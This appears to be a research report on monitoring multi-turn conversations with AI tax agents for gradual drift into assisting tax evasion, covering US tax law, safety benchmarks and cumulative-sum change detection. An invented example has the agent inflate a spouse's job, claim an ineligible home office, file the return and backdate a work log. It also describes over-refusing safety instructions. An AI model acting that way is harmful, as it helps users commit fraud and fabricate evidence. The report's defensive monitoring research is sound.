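# Monitoring multi-turn conversations for gradual drift from lawful tax advice to tax evasion

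## Lawful tax planning, the gray area and evasion in one conversation

An AI tax agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers tax questions and may also do tasks such as filling in a return. A monitor is a separate program or model that observes the agent and can raise an alarm, pause the agent or steer it. Monitoring for gradual drift means following a conversation from its first message to catch an agent that starts with lawful planning, moves on to positions of doubtful legality and ends by helping the user evade tax they owe.

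Taxpayers may lawfully arrange their affairs to owe less tax. Tax evasion is a crime that typically involves a false statement or concealment. Some positions are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, and tax advisers do much of their work in this gray area. An agent that refused every doubtful position would be a poor adviser, but an agent that accepts them can drift by small steps into assisting evasion. There seems to be no published test of a monitor on tax conversations that drift in this way. The law cited here is specific to tax, but most of the other evidence comes from finance, employment, procurement and general work on AI safety.

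### Eight turns with a designer

The following conversation is invented. A self-employed graphic designer in the United States is preparing her income tax return with an agent's help.

| Turn | What happens | Status on the facts known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks what she can deduct. The agent lists software, equipment, professional fees and other business expenses. | Lawful |
| 2 | She mentions that her workroom is also the guest bedroom. The agent explains that a home-office deduction needs space with no personal use. | Lawful |
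| 3 | She asks about her December invoices. The agent explains that, if she reports income when she receives it, a bill she sends in January normally counts toward the next year. | Lawful |
| 4 | She asks about paying her husband. The agent tells her that his wages are deductible if he does real work at fair pay. | Lawful |
| 5 | She says that he helps only a little. The agent suggests a generous job description and high pay. | Gray |
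| 6 | She asks for the largest total deduction. The agent's total includes a home office, counting the whole room. | Unlawful (the crossing point) |
| 7 | She asks the agent to fill in the return. It enters the figures from turn 6. | Unlawful |
| 8 | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, opens an audit. She asks for a record of her husband's hours, and the agent drafts a work log with last year's dates on it. | Unlawful |

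Nothing is wrong with turn 6 on its own. A freelancer who works from a room at home wants every deduction she can get, and a competent human preparer would list the home office. The advice is unlawful only because she doesn't use the room exclusively for work, as she revealed four turns earlier when she mentioned a bed in passing.

The rule behind this is unusually clear for tax law. Section 280A of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, generally bars people from deducting the costs of a home they live in, with exceptions chiefly for a part of the home "exclusively used on a regular basis" for business. The IRS's *Publication 587 (2025), Business Use of Your Home* (2025) gives an example close to the designer's, in which an attorney writes briefs in a den where the family also relaxes and gets no deduction for it. People who store stock or run a daycare at home can be exempt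 from the exclusivity test, but a designer selling her services does neither.

Under the guidance, the business area can be any separately identifiable space, and it needs no permanent partition. If the designer has a desk corner that guests never use, she may well be able to deduct that corner. A monitor that blocked the words "home office" after turn 2 would therefore sometimes block correct advice. At turn 6, the agent should have asked about the corner or left the room out.

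### From a wrong deduction to a crime

A wrong deduction is not by itself evasion. Section 7201 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Attempt to evade or defeat tax*, makes it a felony to wilfully attempt "in any manner" to evade a tax, punishable by up to five years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024), a handbook for federal prosecutors, lists three elements that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt: additional tax owed, an affirmative act of evasion, and wilfulness.

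The criminal case against the designer is weakest on the element of tax owed. Deducting the guest bedroom lowers her taxable profit, so she underpays, but probably not by much. Courts disagree on whether the shortfall has to be substantial, and small sums have sometimes been enough. The manual cites a case in which a court upheld a conviction on $3,358.68 of evaded tax. Deducting one bedroom for a single year might well reduce her tax by less than that. Prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge her over turn 6 alone.

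The husband's wages may make the same element hard to prove for another reason. If the couple file jointly, the wages she deducts are also his taxable income, so the plan may save them little or no income tax. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors that if they can't prove a tax shortfall, they may still have a case about a false return, but not one for evasion.

An affirmative act requires the taxpayer to do something, so failing to file a return does not suffice, whereas people commonly commit the offence by filing a false one. In *Spies* (1943), the Supreme Court gave examples that prosecutors still rely on, including double sets of books, false invoices and the destruction of records, and then extended the list to any conduct likely to mislead or conceal. Even an otherwise legal act can count if the person does it in order to evade tax. In a 1990 case, an employee had signed an "independent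 contractor agreement", an ordinary document, to stop his employer withholding tax, and the court accepted the agreement as an affirmative act. The job description at turn 5 is also a document that small firms routinely write, and whether it is innocent depends on its purpose.

Wilfulness is the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". Turn 2 is also relevant here, because the designer disclosed the guest bed and the agent properly told her the exclusive-use rule. If she now deducts the whole room on her return, the transcript contains both the fact that rules out the deduction and good evidence that she knew the law. She could more plausibly claim an honest mistake if the agent had never explained the rule.

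Real uncertainty about the law, however, can defeat wilfulness. In *United States v. Critzer* (1974), an appeals court reversed the convictions of a woman who had not paid tax on income from businesses on a Cherokee reservation, because different branches of the federal government had reached opposite conclusions on whether she owed any. Prosecutors therefore drop items that depend on debatable readings of the tax code, even when the taxpayer might lose on those items in a civil dispute. This gives the gray area some protection from prosecution, but the protection is limited. Courts have since treated such cases as rare, and one court convicted a man over a foreign-trust arrangement that no court had yet declared illegal, because it plainly broke established principles. The designer could not use this defence for the bedroom, because the meaning of "exclusively" is not in dispute when the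 room contains a guest bed.

Turn 8 is much worse than turn 6 because a log backdated to last year that records hours he did not work is fabricated evidence. The Department of Justice lists making or using false documents, and backdating documents to gain a tax advantage, among 22 kinds of evidence from which courts have inferred wilfulness. The false log also makes turns 6 and 7 look less innocent, since a person who has made an honest mistake has little reason to forge records. The couple could lawfully reconstruct an honest log from memory if they put today's date on it, and it might even help them.

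A human adviser in the agent's place could be guilty of evasion himself, since a person can commit evasion with respect to someone else's tax. The manual cites an attorney convicted of attempting to evade a client's tax. But wilfulness depends on what a person knew and intended, and these cases offer no way to establish it in a language model. A monitor would do better to assess whether the advice or action is unlawful on the facts the user has given so far than to assess the agent's state of mind.

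### Steps that are lawful one at a time

Some tax plans satisfy the wording of every applicable rule and still fail. The main reason in US law is the economic substance doctrine, which judges developed and Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it. For individuals, the section covers only transactions connected with a business or with producing income.

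Suppose the designer sold her computers to a company that her husband owns, leased them back at a high rent, and had the company lend her the rent money. Sales, leases and loans are all lawful. But if the money just goes from the company to her and back, and she keeps using the same computers, the arrangement only produces a deduction. According to the manual's discussion of older case law, courts regard the illegality of sham transactions as settled and look at the substance of a deal over its form.

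The doctrine matters a good deal to monitoring because, under it, an evaluator who checks every step and finds each one valid can still be wrong about the whole. It hardly matters to the eight turns, because a simpler rule settles the question of the husband's pay.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) includes a dataset with something like this property. It contains 36 known tax-minimization strategies, averaging 4.3 steps each, and for each strategy one replacement step that makes the whole plan fail. In one strategy, a trust holds an asset that has lost value, and the plan works only if the US taxpayer has the power to take the trust's assets. If the foreign owner has that power instead, the tax benefit disappears, although the other steps are unchanged.

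### How strong a tax position has to be

Most of the gradations between lawful and unlawful concern civil penalties. US law ranks a position on a tax return by how well the legal authorities (statutes, regulations, court decisions and IRS rulings) support it, and three of these ranks matter here.

"Reasonable basis" is the lowest of the three standards but is still fairly demanding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a position must be significantly better than "not frivolous", and one that is merely arguable fails. "Substantial authority" is stricter. The authorities in favour must be substantial in relation to those against, and more than one position on the same item can pass. "More likely than not" is the strictest, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax* defines it as a greater than 50 percent likelihood that the position would survive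 a challenge.

Tax practitioners put numbers on the lower standards too, often about 20 percent for reasonable basis and about 40 percent for substantial authority. The regulations define both standards in words, so a monitor that used these percentages as thresholds would be applying a practitioners' convention, however sensible, rather than the regulations.

Each rank gives a taxpayer different protection from penalties. An individual who understates her tax by more than $5,000, or by more than 10 percent of the correct amount if that is larger, can owe a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment. For ordinary items, substantial authority protects her even if she does not disclose the position. If she has only a reasonable basis, she must disclose the relevant facts on the return, as The Tax Adviser's *The Accuracy-Related Penalty* explains, though a reasonable basis alone is enough to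 defend against a charge of negligence. The "more likely than not" standard comes up mainly with tax shelters, which are arrangements designed to avoid tax.

Paid preparers have had a similar pair of thresholds since 2008. A preparer needs substantial authority for an undisclosed position and a reasonable basis for a disclosed one, according to *New Bailout Law Bails Out More Than Just Financial Institutions*, a law firm's summary of that year's legislation. This is probably the closest human standard for judging turn 7, where the agent stops advising and fills in the form.

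The guest bedroom deduction, one of the two doubtful items in the conversation, fails all of these standards. The statute requires the space to be used "exclusively" for business, the IRS's own example of a room that doesn't qualify is nearly identical, and disclosing the claim on the return would not change the result.

The husband's pay is harder to classify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compensation for personal services* (2012), wages are deductible if they are reasonable and are in fact payments purely for services. IRS lawyers, in written advice on one taxpayer's case, restated the related rule that money paid in the form of wages is not deductible if it does not actually buy services. Paying him somewhat more than the going rate for work he really does is defensible, or close to it, but paying him a studio manager's salary for posting a parcel twice a month is not. Turn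 5 stays gray because the invented conversation gives no figures, and a monitor reading it would have to wait for them or ask.

Two features of the substantial-authority rule help show when an adviser has begun to drift from lawful advice. First, the standard is objective. The taxpayer's own belief that she has good authority doesn't count, and a professional's opinion counts only through the authorities behind it. An agent's assurance that a deduction is "generally fine" presumably doesn't count either. Second, the chance of escaping an audit is irrelevant. An agent that moves from discussing what the law allows to discussing what the IRS is likely to notice is no longer addressing the legal question, even if everything it says about audit rates is true.

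Researchers who model tax law by computer also grade positions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a "viable" analysis, roughly one with a reasonable basis, from a "correct" one, and note that many viable strategies would lose in court. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) treats the tax due as a set of possible calculations that differ in their degree of legal validity. A monitor with only two labels, lawful and unlawful, would have no suitable label for turn 5.

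All of this is US law, and other countries' rules differ. Germany's tax code, for instance, treats withholding facts that one has a duty to report as evasion, whereas the US offence generally requires a positive act. The United Kingdom has had a general anti-abuse rule since 2013, which covers tax arrangements that could not reasonably be considered a reasonable course of action. Countries also differ on how to decide where a company is located. Fratrič and colleagues note that the European tradition is based on where the company operates, while the British tradition gives more weight to where its managers run it. The same eight turns could therefore get different labels elsewhere, so a monitor has to determine which country's law applies before it labels anything.

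### Turns, trajectories and the crossing point

In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that converses with a user and may also take actions, as it does at turn 7. A *turn* is one user message together with the agent's reply and any action it takes in that reply. The *trajectory* is the sequence of all turns so far. A *turn-level monitor* judges each turn without considering earlier ones, while a *conversation-level monitor* takes the earlier turns into account.

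Let F(t) be the facts the user has given by turn t, and a(t) the agent's advice or action in that turn. The *crossing point* is the first turn t at which a(t) is unlawful given F(t). In the designer's case, F(6) includes the guest bed, so the crossing point is turn 6.

The phrase "given F(t)" means that the agent's advice is judged by the facts it had at the time. If she had not mentioned the bed until turn 7, when asking the agent to fill in the return, the total at turn 6 would have been reasonable advice when the agent gave it. The crossing point would then be turn 7, provided the agent entered the figure. If it went back and corrected the total, the error would not count as a crossing. Tax law treats official advice in a similar way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a favourable IRS ruling ordinarily gives the taxpayer substantial authority, but she loses that protection if she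 left out a material fact or if the facts later turn out to be materially different.

F(t) contains what the user has said, which may be false or incomplete. If a designer never mentions the bed, an honest agent will suggest a home-office deduction, and no monitor could detect the error from the transcript. The crossing point measures the agent's conduct, so a conversation without one can still lead to an unlawful return.

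### How drift differs from a bad answer

*Drift* is a change in the agent's conduct across turns, away from its initial standard. An agent that recommends claiming the guest bedroom at turn 1, and would recommend it to anyone, is giving bad tax advice but has not drifted.

A developer can, in principle, tell the two apart by putting everything the designer said in turns 1 to 5 into one message and giving it to a fresh copy of the agent, along with her request for the largest total. If the fresh copy leaves the bedroom out, something about the conversation changed the first agent's answer. If it includes the bedroom too, the agent is poor at applying the exclusive-use rule to this kind of request, and turn 6 is an ordinary mistake. A developer would fix these failures in different places, but a monitor should catch both because the designer's return is wrong either way.

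Drift is hard to monitor partly because the evidence comes in small pieces. At turn 5 the agent proposes a job description that overstates the job. At turn 6 it answers a request for the largest total without any caution. At turn 7 it enters disputed figures with no note about disclosure. Any one of these could occur in an innocent conversation, so a monitor that flagged each one would raise too many false alarms. But together they justify more suspicion than any of them does alone. This is *accumulated evidence*: many weak warning signs that jointly justify an alarm. A monitor can collect it by giving every turn a risk score and keeping a running total. Prosecutors reason in much the same way. According to the manual, a jury can't infer wilfulness solely from an understatement of income, but may infer it from a consistent pattern of underreporting large amounts.

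A running total of scores may miss turns 2 and 6 completely. Turn 2 is an exemplary answer and should score near zero, and turn 6, taken alone, should score nearly the same. Their sum is also near zero, yet together these two turns contain the first unlawful advice in the conversation. They contain *combined facts*, which are facts from different turns that are harmless apart but make the advice unlawful together. Adding up scores cannot detect combined facts if each turn is scored in isolation. A monitor has to remember the guest bed and take it into account when the home office comes up again.

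The request in turn 8 to write up her husband's hours for last year looks clerical, and many honest people write up their records too late. A turn-level monitor might catch the false dates if it has today's date and the log is explicit enough. It would need turn 5, where she said that he helps only a little, to detect that the hours themselves are invented. An alarm at turn 8 would also come after the agent had already filled in the return.

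The remaining difficulty is choosing what to compare each turn with. If a monitor compares each reply only with the one before it, a sufficiently gradual drift never produces a jump, because the standard of comparison moves with the agent. High pay at turn 5 is a modest step from fair pay at turn 4, and filling in a form at turn 7 is hardly a step from the total at turn 6. Comparing turn 6 with turn 2 shows a plain contradiction, because the agent has claimed a deduction that it had explained she could not have.

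A fixed starting point also has a weakness, because it preserves any error made at the start. If the agent had misstated the exclusive-use rule at turn 2, its later advice would match its earlier advice and the monitor would report nothing. The law is the better reference where the monitor can apply it reliably. The agent's early conduct is easier to obtain, and a monitor with access to both could look more closely when they conflict.

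### When the user pushes, and when the subject merely changes

Drift is a property of the agent's conduct, though the alarming words often come from the user. Suppose the designer asks for the home-office deduction at turn 6, asks again with some irritation at turn 7, and at turn 8 asks how anyone would ever find out about the bed. Each time the agent declines and repeats the rule. The transcript now reads far worse than the original one, but the agent's position hasn't changed. A monitor that scores the user's messages along with the agent's would probably raise an alarm. That alarm is not evidence of drift, though it may still be useful, for instance as a sign that the agent is under pressure and might soon give way.

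In the invented conversation, by contrast, the drift comes mainly from the agent. At turn 5 the designer volunteers the inconvenient fact that her husband does little, and the agent suggests the inflated job description. At turn 6 she asks for the largest total, which any reasonable adviser would take to mean the largest lawful total. She never asks for anything illegal before the return is complete, so a monitor that checked only for bad requests would have had nothing to flag up to that point. Drift that the agent starts unasked is in one respect more worrying, because a user who relies on the agent to know the law, as the designer did, may not realize that anything has changed.

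Sometimes only the topic changes. Someone who begins with deductible software may go on to ask about late-filing penalties, then how the IRS selects returns for audit, then what separates avoidance from evasion. The vocabulary sounds more and more suspicious, but the agent answers every question accurately. A drift measure based on how much the wording differs from turn 1 would score this conversation as bad, and quite possibly as worse than the designer's, whose wording stays on deductions and paperwork to the end.

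New facts can also reverse the advice when the standard stays the same. Suppose the designer mentions at turn 6 that she moved the bed out on July 1 and has used the room only for work since then. If the room meets the other tests, the home office now belongs in the total for the second half of the year. The agent is right to say so, even though this contradicts what it told her at turn 2, because it is applying the same rule to new facts. A monitor that checks replies for consistency therefore has to check them against the current facts.

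## Tests of whether models can judge a single piece of tax or legal advice

A monitor that follows a whole conversation still has to decide whether particular pieces of advice are lawful. If it would misjudge the home-office deduction even when given every fact, remembering that the user mentioned a guest bed earlier won't help. Researchers have tested how well models judge single answers, though seldom on tax. In these tests, models recognize openly criminal requests and replies fairly well, but they are much worse at telling a tax plan that works from one that fails.

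### Working plans and broken plans

The most direct evidence on tax comes from Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who took most of their 36 strategies from the IRS. Twenty-nine come from its public registry of "listed transactions", arrangements the agency regards as abusive. Four come from court cases, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act, and one from an IRS news release. These sources leave out details a taxpayer would need to copy the scheme, so tax-law experts had to reconstruct the steps. There are only 36 strategies because each took the experts at least nine hours.

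The researchers gave each strategy to four models, with the relevant legal texts and the taxpayer's circumstances and goals. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, was a simpler baseline. The models had to say whether each step of an expert's legal analysis was sound, whether the plan as a whole met its goals, and whether it still did after the researchers swapped in the one step that makes it fail. Each question came in two versions, one asking whether the claim was "viable" (roughly, had a reasonable basis) and the other whether it was "correct".

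| Model | Analysis steps accepted, of 193 (viable / correct) | Original plans accepted, of 36 (viable / correct) | Broken plans accepted, of 36 (viable / correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 193 / 166 | 35 / 26 | 12 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 193 / 170 | 35 / 22 | 20 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 185 / 157 | 34 / 31 | 14 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 192 / 178 | 36 / 26 | 31 / 11 |

The figures for whole plans are from the runs in which the models did not see the expert's analysis.

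Some of these scores are weak evidence of ability. The two perfect scores for analysis steps arose because the researchers had revised the analysis until they had answered every objection from o3 and Claude. Similarly, the zeros for broken plans arose because the researchers kept rewriting the ruinous steps until all three reasoning models rejected every plan as incorrect. Nobody knows how many of the original plans are "correct" rather than merely viable, so Claude's 22 could be better or worse than Gemini's 31.

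The most useful column shows how often the models judged the broken plans viable, since a competent tax lawyer would accept none of them. o3 accepted a third and Claude more than half. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the plans had been rewritten to remove ambiguities that misled the models. On the first drafts, the models made "entirely unwarranted factual assumptions" under which the plan would work. A monitor that did the same might read the designer's conversation and assume that she had moved the bed out.

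The models were most lenient when asked about viability, which is unfortunately also the question a developer would naturally choose for a monitor meant to tolerate the gray area.

### Judging what another model wrote

A monitor has to judge advice that another model wrote, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested a similar task. They first had two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, devise complete strategies from the legal texts, facts and goals alone. A tax-law expert graded the 72 results from 0 to 3. A strategy earned a 3 if it worked under the legal texts supplied, met the goals and made basic commercial sense, even if it looked nothing like the original strategy. A strategy that could not be fixed got a 0. o1-preview averaged 1.47 and earned eleven 3s, while Claude averaged 1.23 and earned seven.

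The four models from the earlier test then graded some of these strategies with the same rubric. The researchers compared the models' grades with the expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank the strategies in the same order and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. o3 and Gemini reached 0.48, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 0.30. Claude never gave a grade of 0, and it graded half the strategies more generously than the expert did.

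Models can grade tax answers well when they have the right answer to compare with. In another task, models had to guess one missing step of a known strategy, and the best ones matched the original step only slightly more than half the time. But when o1 graded a sample of such guesses against the original steps, its grades correlated with a human expert's at 0.89. A monitor reading a live conversation has no right answer to compare with. Where the law is as definite as the exclusive-use rule, a developer could supply the rule in advance, which may partly make up for this.

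One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be entirely new. It combines a common trust fund, which pools several parties' investments, with a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund when it sells the losing side for a $100 loss, so $90 of the loss is his. The other investors then put in enough money to shrink his share to 10 percent. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side for a $100 gain, and he reports only $10 of it. Because both sales fall in one year, the plan avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles.

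The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for a precedent and found none. The expert's top grade means that the plan works under the legal texts in the prompt, but a court might still strike it down, perhaps under the economic substance doctrine. A monitor that compared advice with a list of known schemes would have found no match for this one.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores don't measure the best models of late 2026. The reasoning models accepted far fewer broken plans than Llama did, which is some reason to expect newer ones have improved further. The rubric also leaves room for legal judgement, and because only one expert did the grading, we can't tell how closely two tax lawyers would have agreed.

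### Requests that are openly criminal

Safety researchers usually test something simpler, whether a model helps with a plainly illegal request. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,881 requests in English and Chinese, drawn from Chinese court judgments, mock exams for financial analysts and earlier safety datasets. Tax evasion is one of 14 categories, and the published percentages imply 129 tax requests, about 7 percent of the total. Five general-purpose models fully complied with fewer than 3 percent of the plainly worded requests for help with financial crimes. XuanYuan, a Chinese model specialized in finance, complied with 35 percent in English and 19 percent in Chinese.

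The figures are low in large part because the researchers kept only requests that one model, Qwen2.5-32B, consistently refused. This excluded any request subtle enough to get an answer from it. They also counted a reply as a failure only if it scored 10 on a ten-point scale of harmfulness. When they disguised the requests, GPT-5.1 fully complied with 7 of the 25 on tax evasion, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 20.

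*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found far more compliance without disguising the requests. The study used a language model to turn the facts of Chinese and US criminal cases into 5,747 first-person stories, each ending in a request for help, covering 269 types of offence. GPT-4o avoided giving help in only about 57 percent of cases from each country, and Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, in 25 percent of the US cases. The two studies tested mostly different models, but Wang and colleagues also counted any assistance as unsafe and did not drop requests that a model was willing to answer, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

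Their main comparisons group crimes too broadly to isolate tax crimes, but one is relevant to turn 8, where the designer wants a record of hours that her husband didn't work. Models more often gave a deceptive excuse for something the user had already done than helped the user do it. For o3-mini on the US cases, the difference was roughly 14 to 21 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether replies named the right offence. On the US cases, the best model did so 55 percent of the time and GPT-4o 15 percent. These rates reflect what the models mentioned without being asked directly, and a monitor prompted to identify the applicable law might do better.

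### A classifier for specialist language

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier much more like a turn-level monitor. They trained a guard model, which marks messages as safe or unsafe, on finance, medicine and law. Their full dataset has 58,928 prompts, and the test set has 2,275 items, including 964 financial and 540 legal ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's alarms that are right with the share of harmful items it catches.

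ExpGuard scored 94.1 percent on financial prompts, 94.6 percent on legal prompts, 96.7 percent on financial replies and 92.4 percent on legal replies. WildGuard, a strong general-purpose guard model, scored between 82 and 88 percent on the same four measures. OpenAI's moderation service, which screens for general categories of harmful content, scored 0 percent on financial prompts and 0.7 percent on legal ones, so a filter like that would give a developer almost no protection against bad tax advice.

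ExpGuard's advantage over WildGuard comes partly from training on prompts similar to those in the test. GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist prompts for both training and testing, starting from lists of technical terms. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialist data, its overall score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3 percent, about level with WildGuard's 84.4, while its score on replies barely changed. None of ExpGuard's 13 categories of harm is specific to tax, so evasion would have to fall under a category such as fraud or criminal planning. The published scores don't show how well ExpGuard detects tax evasion.

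The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Choi and colleagues had three language models label every item and discarded any that all three put in different categories, which removed nearly 5 percent of the specialist material. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a monitor in use will still have to classify such cases. Labellers might well disagree about Turn 5, for example, because of its generous job description.

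### Why labels disagree

Some disagreements arise because a request and its reply can differ in legality, so one label cannot accurately describe the whole exchange. Suppose the designer asks how to keep cash payments off her return, and the agent tells her to report them and explains which retirement contributions would lower her tax. She has asked for help with evasion but received sound advice. At turn 6, by contrast, she makes an ordinary request and the agent gives her an unlawful total.

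If the request and the reply are labeled separately, a reply that offers lawful planning can count as safe even when the user asked for help with evasion. The grader still has to judge the substance of the reply as well as its wording, because a reply can use the vocabulary of lawful planning while explaining how to evade tax.

Turn 6 would not count as a failure under the rule that Hou and colleagues gave their human annotators. The annotators judged the request and the reply separately, but an exchange counted as a failure only if both were harmful. This suits studies of users who try to trick a model. But it excludes the most important cases of drift that the agent starts itself, because the designer asks for nothing illegal until after the agent has filled in the return.

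Warnings can also make a reply harder to judge. One reply in the same study gave detailed steps for tax evasion and money laundering, then suggested consulting legal experts and mentioned severe penalties. The researchers considered these disclaimers negligible compared with the harm, but the automated grader gave the reply a 9, so it did not count as a failure under the study's main measure. A monitor should probably give such disclaimers no credit, since the user can follow the steps without consulting a lawyer.

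Researchers also differ on what they are labelling. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses a legal scale from 1 to 5, with tax evasion among its indicators. Gray areas score 2 if the reply gives no clear guidance on breaking the law, and minor violations score 3. Turn 5 would score 2 and turn 6 probably 3, so the developer's choice of threshold determines whether the monitor allows doubtful positions. The scale measures how serious the harm is, but a running total of suspicion should measure how likely it is, so adding up these scores would confuse severity with likelihood.

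ExpGuard's "harmful" label covers more than illegal activity. One item asks how to find a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. Choi and colleagues concede that this isn't always illegal but label it harmful, partly because it can break the bookmakers' terms. That is defensible in a general safety filter, but a tax monitor trained on such labels would learn to flag advice that only sounds unscrupulous, including much lawful tax planning.

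### When the judge is too strict

An agent or monitor can also err by rejecting lawful advice. In tests by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, Gemini rejected some sound steps of legal analysis because it lacked the rule that a US company pays no tax on dividends from a US subsidiary it wholly owns. A monitor with that gap would interrupt a correct answer about a common corporate arrangement.

Safety instructions can also tell a model to refuse lawful questions. Hou and colleagues wrote one that tells a financial assistant to refuse any question that "involves, promotes, or attempts to explore" a list of topics, including tax evasion. Read literally, it forbids the agent to explain the difference between avoidance and evasion, which an honest taxpayer may need to know. They judged the instruction by how much it reduced compliance with harmful requests, and an agent that refused everything would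 get a perfect score on that measure.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the small Llama 3.1 model had the highest safety rate on the US cases, 85 percent, but its replies were mostly bare refusals, and only about 1 percent of them both warned the user and suggested a lawful alternative. Since a model can score well on safety by refusing most requests, a fair test of a tax monitor needs many lawful questions that sound suspicious. Choi and colleagues included harmless prompts about the same sensitive terms as their harmful ones, which makes their scores more meaningful than a compliance rate alone.

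### No earlier turns

All of these tests give the model everything it needs in one place. ExpGuard reads a prompt, or a prompt and its reply. An annotator who saw only turn 6 would rightly mark it harmless, and a classifier that agreed would get a full score even though it missed the point where the conversation crossed into tax evasion.

The broken tax plans come closest to testing whether a model can combine facts, because a single changed step defeats a plan whose other steps are sound. But the model in that test reads a short list of steps with the relevant law attached, while in the designer's conversation the decisive fact is a passing remark four turns earlier and section 280A is not provided. The same models would probably accept even more broken plans under those conditions.

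Researchers could test whether a model loses track of facts during a conversation by giving it the facts and steps of one strategy as a list, then spreading them over a dozen turns, and asking the same question at the end of each version. If the model rejects a flawed strategy in the list but accepts it in the conversation, it has lost track of the facts. If it accepts the strategy in both, improving its memory won't fix the error.

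## The theory of detecting a change from many weak signals

A monitor can raise a sound alarm even when the score for every single turn is uncertain, if it combines the scores well. Statisticians have worked on this problem, called sequential change detection, since the middle of the last century. They first studied it for factories, where an inspector measures items one after another and wants to notice quickly that a machine has slipped out of adjustment, without stopping the line for every odd item. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses, including power networks, epidemics and seismology. For a tax agent, the measurement is a *risk score*, a number from 0 to 1 that the monitor gives each turn, with a higher number meaning the turn is more likely harmful.

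### The running sum

Suppose vague questions about paying a relative are three times as common in conversations where the agent has begun to drift as in lawful ones. One such question should triple the odds that drift has begun. Two should multiply the odds by nine, provided the second isn't a consequence of the first. Sums are easier to track than products over a long conversation, so statisticians add logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies is called the *log-likelihood ratio*. It is 1.10 for a ratio of three, 0 for a turn that is equally common in both kinds of conversation, and negative for a turn that is more common in lawful ones.

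Developers rarely know those frequencies, but a monitor can estimate the log-likelihood ratio from the risk score r. The *log-odds* of r are ln(r / (1 − r)), which is 0 when r is 0.5 and about −2.20 when r is 0.10. The monitor subtracts a fixed number, the *allowance*, from the log-odds of each turn. If one in ten of the turns used to train the scorer was harmful, and its scores are accurate probabilities, then by Bayes' rule subtracting an allowance of −2.20 gives exactly the log-likelihood ratio. A score of 0.25 then gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1.10, which is a likelihood ratio of three. Few scorers are that accurate, so a developer will usually have to adjust the allowance using real conversations.

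The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed in 1954, keeps a running total G of these differences:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + log-odds of the risk score at turn t − allowance), with G(0) = 0

The monitor raises an alarm at the first turn where G reaches a threshold.

The floor at zero prevents a long run of innocent turns from delaying an alarm. Without it, twenty innocent turns scoring 0.05 each would leave the total at about −15. If the agent then began to score 0.40 on every turn, it would take eleven turns to set off an alarm at a threshold of 4.5, compared with three turns with the floor. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives the floor from a series of separate tests. Whenever the evidence favours "no change", the current test ends and a new one starts from zero. In effect, the rule treats every turn so far as a possible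 start of the drift and uses the one with the strongest evidence.

### The designer's eight turns, scored

The scores below are invented, like the conversation. The allowance is −2.20, the threshold is 4.5, and the scorer sees each turn alone.

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Log-odds minus allowance | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −2.44 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
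| 4 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 1.58 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 4.94 (alarm) |
| 7 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 2.00 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.40 | 11.34 |

The alarm comes at turn 6, the crossing point, so the *detection lead* (the number of turns by which an alarm precedes the crossing point) is zero. If the monitor checks each reply before the user sees it, the alarm comes just in time to hold back the false total. A turn-level monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 does not raise an alarm until turn 8, when the agent has already filled in the return and is backdating a work log.

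This comparison is slightly biased toward the running sum, because a turn-level cut-off of 0.40 would also have caught turn 6. Whether the sum is better depends on how often lawful conversations contain one isolated score of 0.40 and how often they contain a string of middling scores. The scores in this example are invented, so they can't show how often either happens.

The alarm's timing is also sensitive to individual scores. Of the 4.94 points at turn 6, 1.57 came from the lawful turns 3 and 4 (the December invoices and the husband's wages). If the scorer had given those turns 0.08 each, the alarm would have come at turn 7. Turn 6 itself gets 0.40 only because this scorer gives a higher score when a request for the largest total is answered without a caution. A scorer that treated the answer as an ordinary list of deductions and gave it 0.05 would have brought G down to 2.40. G would then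 have risen to 4.40 at turn 7, just short of the threshold, and the alarm would have come at turn 8, no sooner than with the simpler rule.

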